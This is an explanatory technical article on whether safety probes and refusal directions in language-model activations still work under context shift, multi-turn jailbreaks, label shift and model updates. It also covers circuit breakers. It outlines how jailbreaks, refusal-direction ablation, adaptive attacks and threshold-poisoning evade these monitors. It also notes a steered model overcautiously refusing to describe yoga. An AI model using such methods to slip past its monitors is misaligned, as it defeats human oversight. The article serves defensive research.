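# Does a safety boundary in a model's internal representations hold as the conversation changes?

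## What a safety boundary inside a language model is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to answer ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. Some users try to get past the refusal by changing their wording, which is called a jailbreak. Many filters against jailbreaks inspect the text, while other defences use the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. These numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests, often so regularly that a flat surface can separate the two groups. That surface is the safety boundary. Developers fit it on example conversations (the source contexts) and then rely on it in others (the target contexts), which may be longer, involve role play, or come from an attacker using a method that was not in the examples.

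### From text to activations

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what happens at layer $l$ to the token at position $i$ as two additions, leaving out some technical detail:

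$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at layer $l$. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It adds to token $i$ a weighted mixture of information from positions 1 to $i$, so nothing later in the conversation can affect that token's activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

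The same sentence therefore produces different activations in different conversations. A token's identity determines only its starting vector. In a chat, the input also includes the earlier messages, the model's replies, any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), and chat-template tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) measured the effect on three open models by running the final message of an attack conversation once with its full history and once alone. Harmful cases were generally easier to tell from benign ones when the history was included. Some of the evidence of harm was in the earlier turns and reached the final message through attention.

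Every token has its own activation at every layer, so whoever builds a detector must choose which activations to use. Common choices are those at the last token of the user's message and at the template tokens between the message and the reply. By either point, the model has processed the whole request.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the difference of class means. Collect activations for harmful and harmless examples at one layer and one position, average each group, and subtract:

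$$d = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, and the score $s(x)$ measures how far it lies along the safety direction $d$. If the threshold sits halfway between the two projected means, the rule amounts to asking which mean is nearer:

$$\|a-\mu_{\text{safe}}\|^2 > \|a-\mu_{\text{harm}}\|^2 \iff d\cdot a > \tfrac{1}{2}\, d\cdot(\mu_{\text{harm}}+\mu_{\text{safe}})$$

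The boundary is then the plane that crosses the line between the means at its midpoint, at a right angle. The method needs no optimisation and very little data. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used it in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* to build a detector for breaches of written rules from about ten labelled pairs per dataset.

The difference of means ignores how widely each group spreads around its average. An entry of the activation that swings with topic or length in both groups gets as much say as a steady one. Logistic regression takes the spread into account. It models the probability of harm as

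$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a(x)+b)}}$$

and picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ matters because activations have thousands of entries and the training sets often only hundreds of examples, so that many different planes would separate the examples perfectly. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained a probe of this type on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and chose its layer by cross-validation on the same prompts. With few examples the two methods come out close together, as Sadhu and colleagues note.

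Either method picks up whatever distinguishes the two groups in the data, which may not be harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction as a difference of means at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, the scores along that direction depended on which token ended the instruction. A boundary that depends on the final token would fail when people ended their requests differently.

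### From a score to a decision

A probe outputs a score, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. Tehabsim and colleagues use the standard recipe. They take a calibration set $C$ of harmless prompts, fix a budget $\alpha$ for false alarms, and set the threshold $\tau$ at the level that only a share $\alpha$ of the harmless scores exceeds:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau_\alpha$$

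$Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile, so a 5 percent budget puts $\tau$ at the 95th percentile. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag.

Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so a detector with a good AUROC can still make bad decisions. Suppose 6 percent of harmless messages score above every attack and the other 94 percent score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.94. But if the detector may flag at most 5 percent of harmless messages, the threshold falls inside that top 6 percent, and the detector misses every attack.

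Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly this pattern. One detector they tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with stored examples layer by layer. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against an attack on Llama-2 that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. It caught 11.4 percent of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4 percent, and all of them at 7.6 percent. Their logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.882 on the same attack and caught 0.2 percent of the attacks when the false positive rate was set to 5 percent. When false positives were limited to 1 percent, no detector that works on model internals caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks, averaged over twelve attack families, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962.

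The threshold also depends on which harmless messages are used to set it. When the same team calibrated the logistic-regression probe to a 5 percent false-alarm rate on 200 curated instructions, it flagged between 12.4 and 19.8 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Recalibrating on real traffic brought false alarms back to near 5 percent, but average detection fell from 95.4 to 70.5 percent on Llama-2 and from 76.5 to 40.3 percent on Vicuna. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar miss in monitors for AI agents, where a threshold meant to give 10 percent false positives gave 18.67 percent on the test data. The chance of a gap that large would be under 0.2 percent if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

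A new threshold fixes some of these failures but not others. Sadhu and colleagues fitted one direction on a pool of datasets and tested it on a dataset left out of the pool, repeating this eleven times. AUROC averaged 0.728, against 0.849 for directions fitted on each dataset's own data, so the direction kept some of its ability to rank cases, though a simple word-count model did equally well on average. But the threshold failed when carried across domains, giving false positive rates of 77 to 94 percent. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five detectors with AUROC of at least 0.996 on their source data fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on matched harmful and harmless cases. Choosing a new threshold from labelled matched cases still left an error of 23 to 33 percent, because the ranking itself had become less accurate.

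### The refusal direction and its successors

Much of this work goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who asked in 2024 whether one direction controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference of means at every layer and every template token after the instruction. That gave a large set of candidate directions. They then kept the one that, on separate validation prompts, best suppressed refusal when they removed it and best caused refusal when they added it, with little other change in behaviour. To remove a direction $\hat r$ of length 1, one subtracts from each activation its component along it:

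$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

When this change was applied at all layers and positions, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Even in that paper, the effect of removing the direction varied with context. After the removal, Llama-2 7B gave harmful output for 22.6 percent of test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9 percent without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

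Later work has kept the method but no longer assumes a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for refusal directions and found several independent ones. It also found cones, which are sets of directions built from a few basis vectors with non-negative weights, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine between two such directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a signal for harmfulness that is distinct from the one for refusal. So a phrase like "the safety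 direction" has no definite meaning unless the layer, token position and dataset are specified.

### Reading, steering and training

A probe only reads the boundary. It computes a score, perhaps raises an alarm, and leaves the model as it was.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) built vectors, each from one type of jailbreak, and subtracted them while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. Every vector reduced the average success rate from 100 percent to below 14 percent, while a random vector of equal length left it between 57 and 71 percent. This is good evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but weak evidence that it would make a good detector. Joad and colleagues steered along 11 different directions and found that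 all of them gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing innocent ones, so a successful steering experiment cannot show which direction a probe should use.

Training goes further and changes the model's weights so that harmful and harmless activations move apart, or so that harmful ones fall where the model refuses. Circuit breakers are the best-known example. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) penalises the model when the cosine between a harmful prompt's activation $h$ and a safety direction $v$ is below a margin $m$, using a term of the form $\max(0,\, m-\cos(h,v))$. Because activations change with the weights, directions taken from the original model gradually go out of date, so *HARC* recomputes them at intervals during training. The recomputing stops when training ends, and protection in a new kind of conversation then depends on whether the learned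 separation extends to it.

### Attacks spread over several messages

Multi-turn attacks are the most obvious challenge to a boundary fitted to single requests. The attacker spreads the harmful purpose over several messages, each of which may look innocent. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that opens on a harmless topic related to the goal and escalates in small steps, each building on the model's last reply. *Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ActorAttack, which splits the purpose over questions about people and things connected with the harmful subject. The published version of that paper, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2025), describes the weakness as a "natural distribution shift" between the attack prompts and the original toxic ones. X-Teaming automates multi-turn attacks with several cooperating AI agents that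 plan, refine and check them, according to the summary in *THRD* (2026), a paper on defences. *RED QUEEN* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that conceal the harmful purpose across the turns.

The defender can score the conversation again after every message and raise an alarm the first time the score reaches the threshold, as *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. Each message is then another chance for a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per message, a harmless conversation of 24 messages would trigger at least one alarm 21 percent of the time if the messages were independent. The true figure is probably lower because the messages are not independent, but a threshold chosen for single requests is still wrong for repeated scoring.

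The activations themselves may move as well. Suppose a new context shifts the average harmless activation by $c_{\text{safe}}$ and the average harmful one by $c_{\text{harm}}$. The gap between the average scores along a frozen direction $w$, one carried over unchanged, becomes

$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}) + w\cdot(c_{\text{harm}}-c_{\text{safe}})$$

If both groups move equally far along $w$, the gap between them is unchanged and only the threshold is wrong (an offset). If the gap along $w$ shrinks but the groups stay apart along another direction, the boundary needs refitting on labelled examples from the new context (a rotation). If the gap becomes negative, harmful cases now tend to score lower than harmless ones (an inversion). If the groups overlap along every direction, no flat boundary will separate them (an overlap). With labelled data from the new context, a developer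 could measure which of these has happened. But developers usually deploy the boundary before the attack exists, so they have to ask what must be true for a boundary fitted on some contexts to work on others.

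## What domain adaptation theory promises about a boundary used in a new context

Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that studies when a classifier trained on one kind of data will work on another. A common example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new person. A domain is a distribution of inputs and a rule that labels each input. For a safety boundary, the inputs are activations, the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", and the two domains are the source and target contexts. The target may be a long document or a conversation of many turns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists both among the changes that activation probes handle badly.

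### The bound

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of boundaries that a developer is willing to use, for example all flat ones. For a boundary $h$ in this set, let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target cases that it gets wrong. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

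$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

The second term contains the divergence between source and target inputs. Take two boundaries $h$ and $h'$, and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

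$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|$$

The hat in the bound marks an estimate from $m$ unlabelled examples of each context. The joint error $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty weight in logistic regression) is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single boundary in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

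The last term accounts for random variation in the samples. It grows with $v$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of boundaries is. For flat boundaries, $v$ is the number of entries in the activation vector plus one.

The proof is short. Call the boundary that reaches the joint error $h^*$, and write $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ for the share of inputs on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Leaving out the sampling term,

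$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\;\le\;\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\lambda$$

The first step holds because $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The second replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source, which can be lower by at most half the divergence. The third holds because two boundaries can disagree on a source case only if one of them gets it wrong.

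Papers differ by a factor of two in how they define the divergence. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, drop the 2 from the definition and the ½ from the bound, which leaves the bound unchanged. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, drop the 2 but keep the ½, so their divergence term is half the size it should be.

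### What the terms mean for a chat model

The source error is the easiest term to measure. A developer holds back some labelled source examples and counts the mistakes the boundary makes on them, which are usually few.

The divergence measures how different the two sets of activations look to the chosen kind of boundary. To approximate it, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which takes no labels for harm. If $e_S$ is the share of source inputs that it takes for target inputs, and $e_T$ the share of target inputs that it takes for source inputs, the estimate is

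$$\hat d = 2\,\big(1-(e_S+e_T)\big)$$

It runs from 0, when the classifier can only guess, to 2, when it is always right. The true divergence in the bound may be larger.

For chat data the divergence estimate is likely to be high, because activations carry a lot of information about format, length and origin. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of 18 prompt datasets an example came from. It was right 89 percent of the time from raw activations and 96.6 percent of the time from features extracted from them. Even a two-way classifier with 89 percent accuracy on samples of equal size would put half the divergence at 0.78. The bound would then allow an error rate worse than chance, although the differences the classifier had picked up might have nothing to do with harm.

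The joint error is small only if some single boundary works well in both contexts. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, where they could assume a small joint error because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. For safety, the equivalent assumption is that some feature of the activations indicates harm in the same way for a blunt question and for the tenth turn of a role play. Checking this requires labelled examples from the new context, and a developer with enough of those could train on them.

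The sampling term is too large to give a useful bound at this scale. Activations with 4,096 entries give $v=4{,}097$. With 10,000 unlabelled conversations from each context, the term is about 11, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 260 million conversations from each context.

More data would shrink the sampling term, but no amount of unlabelled data reveals the joint error. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method can overcome this limit, even under covariate shift, the strong assumption that the mix of inputs changes but any given input has the same label in both contexts. In the paper's example, source and target points alternate along a line at a small distance $\xi$. All source points have label 0 and all target points have label 1. The divergence is only $\xi$, and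 a simple threshold can fit either context perfectly, but the joint error is $1-\xi$. A learner without target labels cannot distinguish this case from one in which the target points also have label 0. Any rule it produces has target errors that add up to 1 across the two cases, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The paper also proves that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough for successful adaptation when the divergence is large.

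A company may have millions of unlabelled conversations and still learn from them only that the new ones look different. It needs labelled tests to find out whether the boundary works on the new ones.

### Four movements and a test that separates them

A small example shows what such a test should measure. Suppose that scores along the safety direction are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, that the mean is −2 for harmless cases and 2 for harmful ones, and that both are equally common. With a threshold of 0, the detector misclassifies 2.3 percent of each class. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean 4 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(4/\sqrt2)=0.998$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

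If a new context adds an offset of −2 to every score, the harmful scores centre on the threshold and the detector misses half of them. The AUROC is still 0.998 because the order of the cases has not changed, and moving the threshold to −2 restores the original error rate. If thresholds on this score are the only boundaries allowed, every term of the bound except the sampling term can be calculated exactly. The source error is 0.023, half the divergence is 0.342, and the joint error is 0.160, achieved by a compromise threshold at −1. These three terms add up to a bound of 0.525 on the target error, which is actually 0.25.

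Offsets of this kind occur in practice. Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while updating the underlying model (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*). In the worst of 18 main comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase, without new labels. Thresholds also fail when the prompts change but the model does not, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with real users' messages. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a threshold chosen to block 1 percent of a general instruction dataset blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts in a benchmark.

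A rotation needs a second dimension. Suppose the source classes are centred at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis, and the new context moves those centres to −2 and 2 on the vertical axis. Both classes then centre on 0 along the frozen horizontal direction, so the AUROC is 0.5. Refitting the boundary on labelled target cases recovers the vertical direction and raises the AUROC to 0.998. A diagonal boundary trained on both contexts would misclassify 7.9 percent of cases in each context, so wider training data would have helped here.

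Smaller rotations do much less damage. If the line between the classes turns by an angle $\theta$, the frozen boundary has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(2\sqrt2\,\cos\theta\big)$$

which is 0.990 at 35 degrees and 0.921 at 60 degrees. This agrees with *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), in which further training of a model turned the safety direction by 17 to 35 degrees while the original probe kept similar accuracy. An angle between two directions is therefore poor evidence that a probe has failed.

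At 180 degrees the formula gives 0.002. The classes are inverted, with harmful cases now centred on −2 and harmless ones on 2, so the detector flags almost everything harmless and passes almost everything harmful. The signal is as strong as before, and refitting the boundary recovers it by changing the sign.

In a complete overlap, the frozen and the refitted boundary both score 0.5.

| Movement | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Remedy |
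|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.998 | None needed |
| Offset by −2 | 75% | 0.998 | 0.998 | New threshold |
| Rotation by 90° | 50% | 0.5 | 0.998 | Refit |
| Inversion | 2.3% | 0.002 | 0.998 | Refit for that context |
| Overlap | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No flat boundary works |

Frozen accuracy, frozen AUROC and refitted AUROC together distinguish the four movements. Accuracy alone is not enough, because any of the four could lower it. If the frozen AUROC has not fallen, the problem is the threshold. If it has, the refitted AUROC shows whether a flat boundary can still recover the information.

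The refitted boundary must be tested on target cases that it was not trained on, since it could separate its own training cases perfectly even if the classes overlapped. Even if its AUROC is low, a curved boundary might still separate the classes.

Real changes can also combine these movements. If the two means move closer together, to −1 and 1, the classes partly overlap. The frozen and refitted AUROC both fall to 0.921, and even the best threshold misclassifies 16 percent of cases. Shire and Kim cite simulations by Varshney in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift in scores, but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal.

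### When the meaning of the score depends on the context

A developer can correct an inversion in the new context by changing the detector's sign, but the detector would then fail in the original context, where it still has to work.

Suppose that the activations also contain a feature $c$ marking the context, and that $c$ and the safety score $s$ are each either 1 or −1. A high score means harm in the source context ($c=1$), but a low score means harm in the target context ($c=-1$). The harmful cases are then at $(s,c)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the harmless ones at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so each class occupies a pair of opposite corners of a square. This is the exclusive-or pattern, a standard example of what linear classifiers cannot learn.

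A flat boundary flags a case when $w_1s+w_2c+b>0$. To flag both harmful corners, it needs $w_1+w_2+b>0$ and $-w_1-w_2+b>0$, and adding these gives $b>0$. To pass both harmless corners, it needs $w_1-w_2+b\le0$ and $-w_1+w_2+b\le0$, and adding these gives $b\le0$. No $b$ satisfies both conditions, so the boundary misclassifies at least one corner. With four tight clusters of equal size, each corner holds half the cases of one context. The joint error of flat boundaries is therefore 0.5, and the best of them is perfect in one context and no better than guessing in the other.

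A nonlinear rule that flags a case when $s\cdot c>0$ classifies all four corners correctly. Two flat boundaries also work if the value of $c$ determines which one applies. Either solution requires labelled examples from both contexts. In the source data $c$ is always 1, so it contains no evidence that the sign will have to change.

### Why making the contexts look alike can fail

Many methods try to reduce the divergence because it is one of the terms a developer can estimate. They transform the inputs until source and target look the same, then train a classifier on the result. Domain-adversarial training, for example, penalises features that reveal the context. Zhao and colleagues showed with a simple example that making source and target look the same can make a solvable problem unsolvable.

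Their source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Their target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either context, so the joint error is 0. Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both contexts cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the divergence is 0. But the source label is now 1 in the upper half of the interval and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any rule is wrong in exactly one context at every point, and therefore

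$$\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)=1 \quad\text{for every } h$$

A classifier with no source error can still get every target case wrong. The bound holds in that case because the joint error has risen from 0 to 1, but no one could detect the rise without target labels.

The same thing happens in the exclusive-or example if a method removes the context feature $c$. The contexts then look identical, and harmful cases from one coincide with harmless cases from the other, so no rule of any shape can separate them. To interpret the score, the detector may need a feature that reveals the context.

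Johansson and colleagues give an example in which a good rule is still available after alignment, but the developer cannot tell it from a bad one. Points lie in a square divided into quadrants, and the label depends only on whether a point is in the upper half. Source points are in the upper left and lower right quadrants, and target points are in the lower left and upper right. The rule "left" therefore predicts the label as well as "upper" does in the source, but is always wrong in the target. Both rules have zero source error, and both have zero divergence because each coordinate by itself has the same distribution in both contexts. For a safety probe, the vertical coordinate might be harm and the horizontal one tone, with blunt harmful requests and polite harmless ones in training, then polite harmful requests and blunt harmless ones in use. Invariant risk minimization tries to choose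 between such rules by comparing several labelled training contexts, so it cannot help when there is only one.

They also prove that restricting a classifier to a learned representation, instead of the full input, never increases the divergence or reduces the joint error. A falling divergence is therefore weak evidence that a method has made a boundary safer to use in a new context.

### Harmful cases are common in training and rare in use

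Safety datasets contain a much larger share of harmful messages than ordinary traffic does. Arditi and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, and 47 percent of the examples in Fomin's collection are malicious. Suppose 1 percent of messages in use are harmful. If only the proportions change, and the harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before, this is label shift.

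Label shift is fairly mild for a frozen boundary. The AUROC, miss rate and false positive rate all stay the same, because they depend only on how scores are distributed within the classes. But the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful messages are. In the example with means at −2 and 2, that share falls from 97.7 percent when the classes are equally common to 30 percent when 1 percent of messages are harmful.

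The trouble is much worse for a method that forces the two contexts to look alike. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound for this case. Write $Y$ for the labels and $Z$ for the transformed inputs, and let $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that runs from 0 to 1. If the labels differ between contexts at least as much as the transformed inputs do, then

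$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

With perfect alignment, the second distance is 0. For harm rates of 47 percent and 1 percent, the two errors must then add up to at least 0.128.

A direct argument gives a larger figure. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution in both contexts, any detector that reads them flags the same share of messages in both. A detector that is perfect on the source flags 47 percent of messages there, so it also flags 47 percent in use, where at least 46 of every 100 messages are then false alarms. Changing the share flagged moves errors from one context to the other, but the two error rates still sum to at least 0.46.

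Zhao and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they used domain-adversarial training on pairs of digit datasets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

Aligning each class separately avoids the problem. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound that applies when harmful cases have the same distribution of activations in both contexts, and harmless cases do too. The source and target errors of any boundary then add up to at most twice the larger of its miss rate and false positive rate on the source, however much the class frequencies differ between contexts. But when the frequencies do differ, *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) points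 out that no transformation can match the contexts both as a whole and class by class, unless the class distributions are redundant.

Under the same condition a developer can estimate the share of harmful messages without target labels. If the detector flags a share $f$ of traffic, the estimate for two classes is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{f-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{miss rate}-\text{FPR}}$$

If both error rates are 2.3 percent and 3.2 percent of messages are flagged, the estimated share of harmful messages is 1 percent. But a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If 1 percent of messages were harmful and the false positive rate in use were 3.3 percent, using 2.3 percent in the formula would give an estimate twice as high as the true share.

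The guarantee fails under conditional shift, where the distribution of activations within a class changes, and all four movements are conditional shifts. Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for the full text, since the same conversation deserves the same label wherever it occurs. But a probe reads only one or a few activations, and Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail after a transformation that loses information. Two conversations that people would label differently may give the probe almost the same input.

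### What the bound leaves open

The bound is an upper limit on error, so a high value does not mean that a boundary will fail. When a classifier can separate source from target perfectly, half the divergence equals 1, and the bound allows any error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, describe this as the usual outcome in real settings. Fomin's data illustrate how the actual loss can be smaller than the bound allows. The datasets were easy to tell apart, yet probe AUROC on unseen datasets fell from 0.996 to 0.912, a serious loss but not a collapse.

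Later theory has helped only partly. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 bounds of this kind. By their count, 22 contain a term that requires target labels to estimate, and none of the bounds had been computed in full in its original paper. The two researchers calculated four bounds on simple image tasks under deliberately favourable conditions, and all four were above 1, too high to be informative. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to tighten the sampling term.

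The divergence is more useful for comparisons. In the review experiments of Ben-David and colleagues, target error was higher when the source products were more distant from the target, even though the bound was not numerically meaningful. A developer choosing among several training sets could likewise compare them by their divergence from the target, provided that the joint error is small for all of them.

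Rosenfeld and Garg obtained a tighter bound by considering only the boundary in use. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled target data. If the critic still rarely disagrees on the target data, the first classifier's error there is probably low. On image benchmarks, one version of this bound held for 98.9 percent of the shifts they tried, and for 75 percent when the classifier had been trained to hide the difference between domains. The method assumes that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's labels. They justify this assumption by arguing that nobody picked the target data to make the classifier fail. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) refines the method and relies on the same assumption.

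Jailbreaks violate that assumption, because an attacker can try many wordings and keep those that get through. The original bound still holds for whatever distribution of messages the attacker settles on, but its terms must be measured on that distribution, and the developer measured them on an earlier one. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The attack shifted only the harmful cases, rather than shifting all cases by the same offset.

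An attacker can exploit even the simplest repair, resetting the detector's threshold. Shire and Kim contaminated 1 percent of a store of 1,000 prompts with harmful prompts that the probe scored highly, then reset the threshold for 1 percent false positives on that store. Because the harmful prompts had the highest scores, the threshold rose to their level, and the detector then flagged at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts.

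## Training a model to separate safe from harmful states

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but if an attack gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers. They argue that many different prompts can produce the same harmful answer, so disrupting those states should work whatever the prompt was. This argument holds in new kinds of conversation only if the states behind a harmful answer are much the same there as in training.

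### How circuit breakers work

Training starts with two copies of the same model. One stays frozen for comparison. The other has small matrices, called LoRA adapters, added to its layers, and training changes only these adapters. For the same text $x$, the frozen model computes activations $a_{\text{old}}(x)$ and the trainable model computes $a_{\text{new}}(x)$.

Each training step runs a batch of harmful examples $x_h$ through both models and computes the rerouting loss:

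$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(a_{\text{new}}(x_h),\,a_{\text{old}}(x_h))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and 0 when the new activation is at a right angle to the old one. The maximum keeps the loss at 0 if the cosine becomes negative, so training does not push the activation towards the opposite direction.

The same step runs harmless examples $x_r$ through both models and measures how far their activations have moved:

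$$L_{\text{retain}}=\big\|a_{\text{new}}(x_r)-a_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L = k\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{reroute}} + k\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They trained for 150 steps with 16 examples per step, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

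The rerouting loss penalizes the old direction but doesn't specify a new one. Many directions satisfy it, since the vectors at a right angle to a given vector in a 4,096-dimensional space span 4,095 dimensions. The later layers then receive activations unlike those of the original model, and the text often becomes incoherent. Under attack, a typical model with circuit breakers begins a harmful answer and then produces gibberish.

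The finished model has no explicit score or threshold. Its safety boundary is implicit, and lies between the texts whose activations the adapters divert and the texts whose activations they leave alone. If the boundary is in the wrong place in a new context, a developer can't use the easiest fix, which is to reset a threshold, and has to train the model again.

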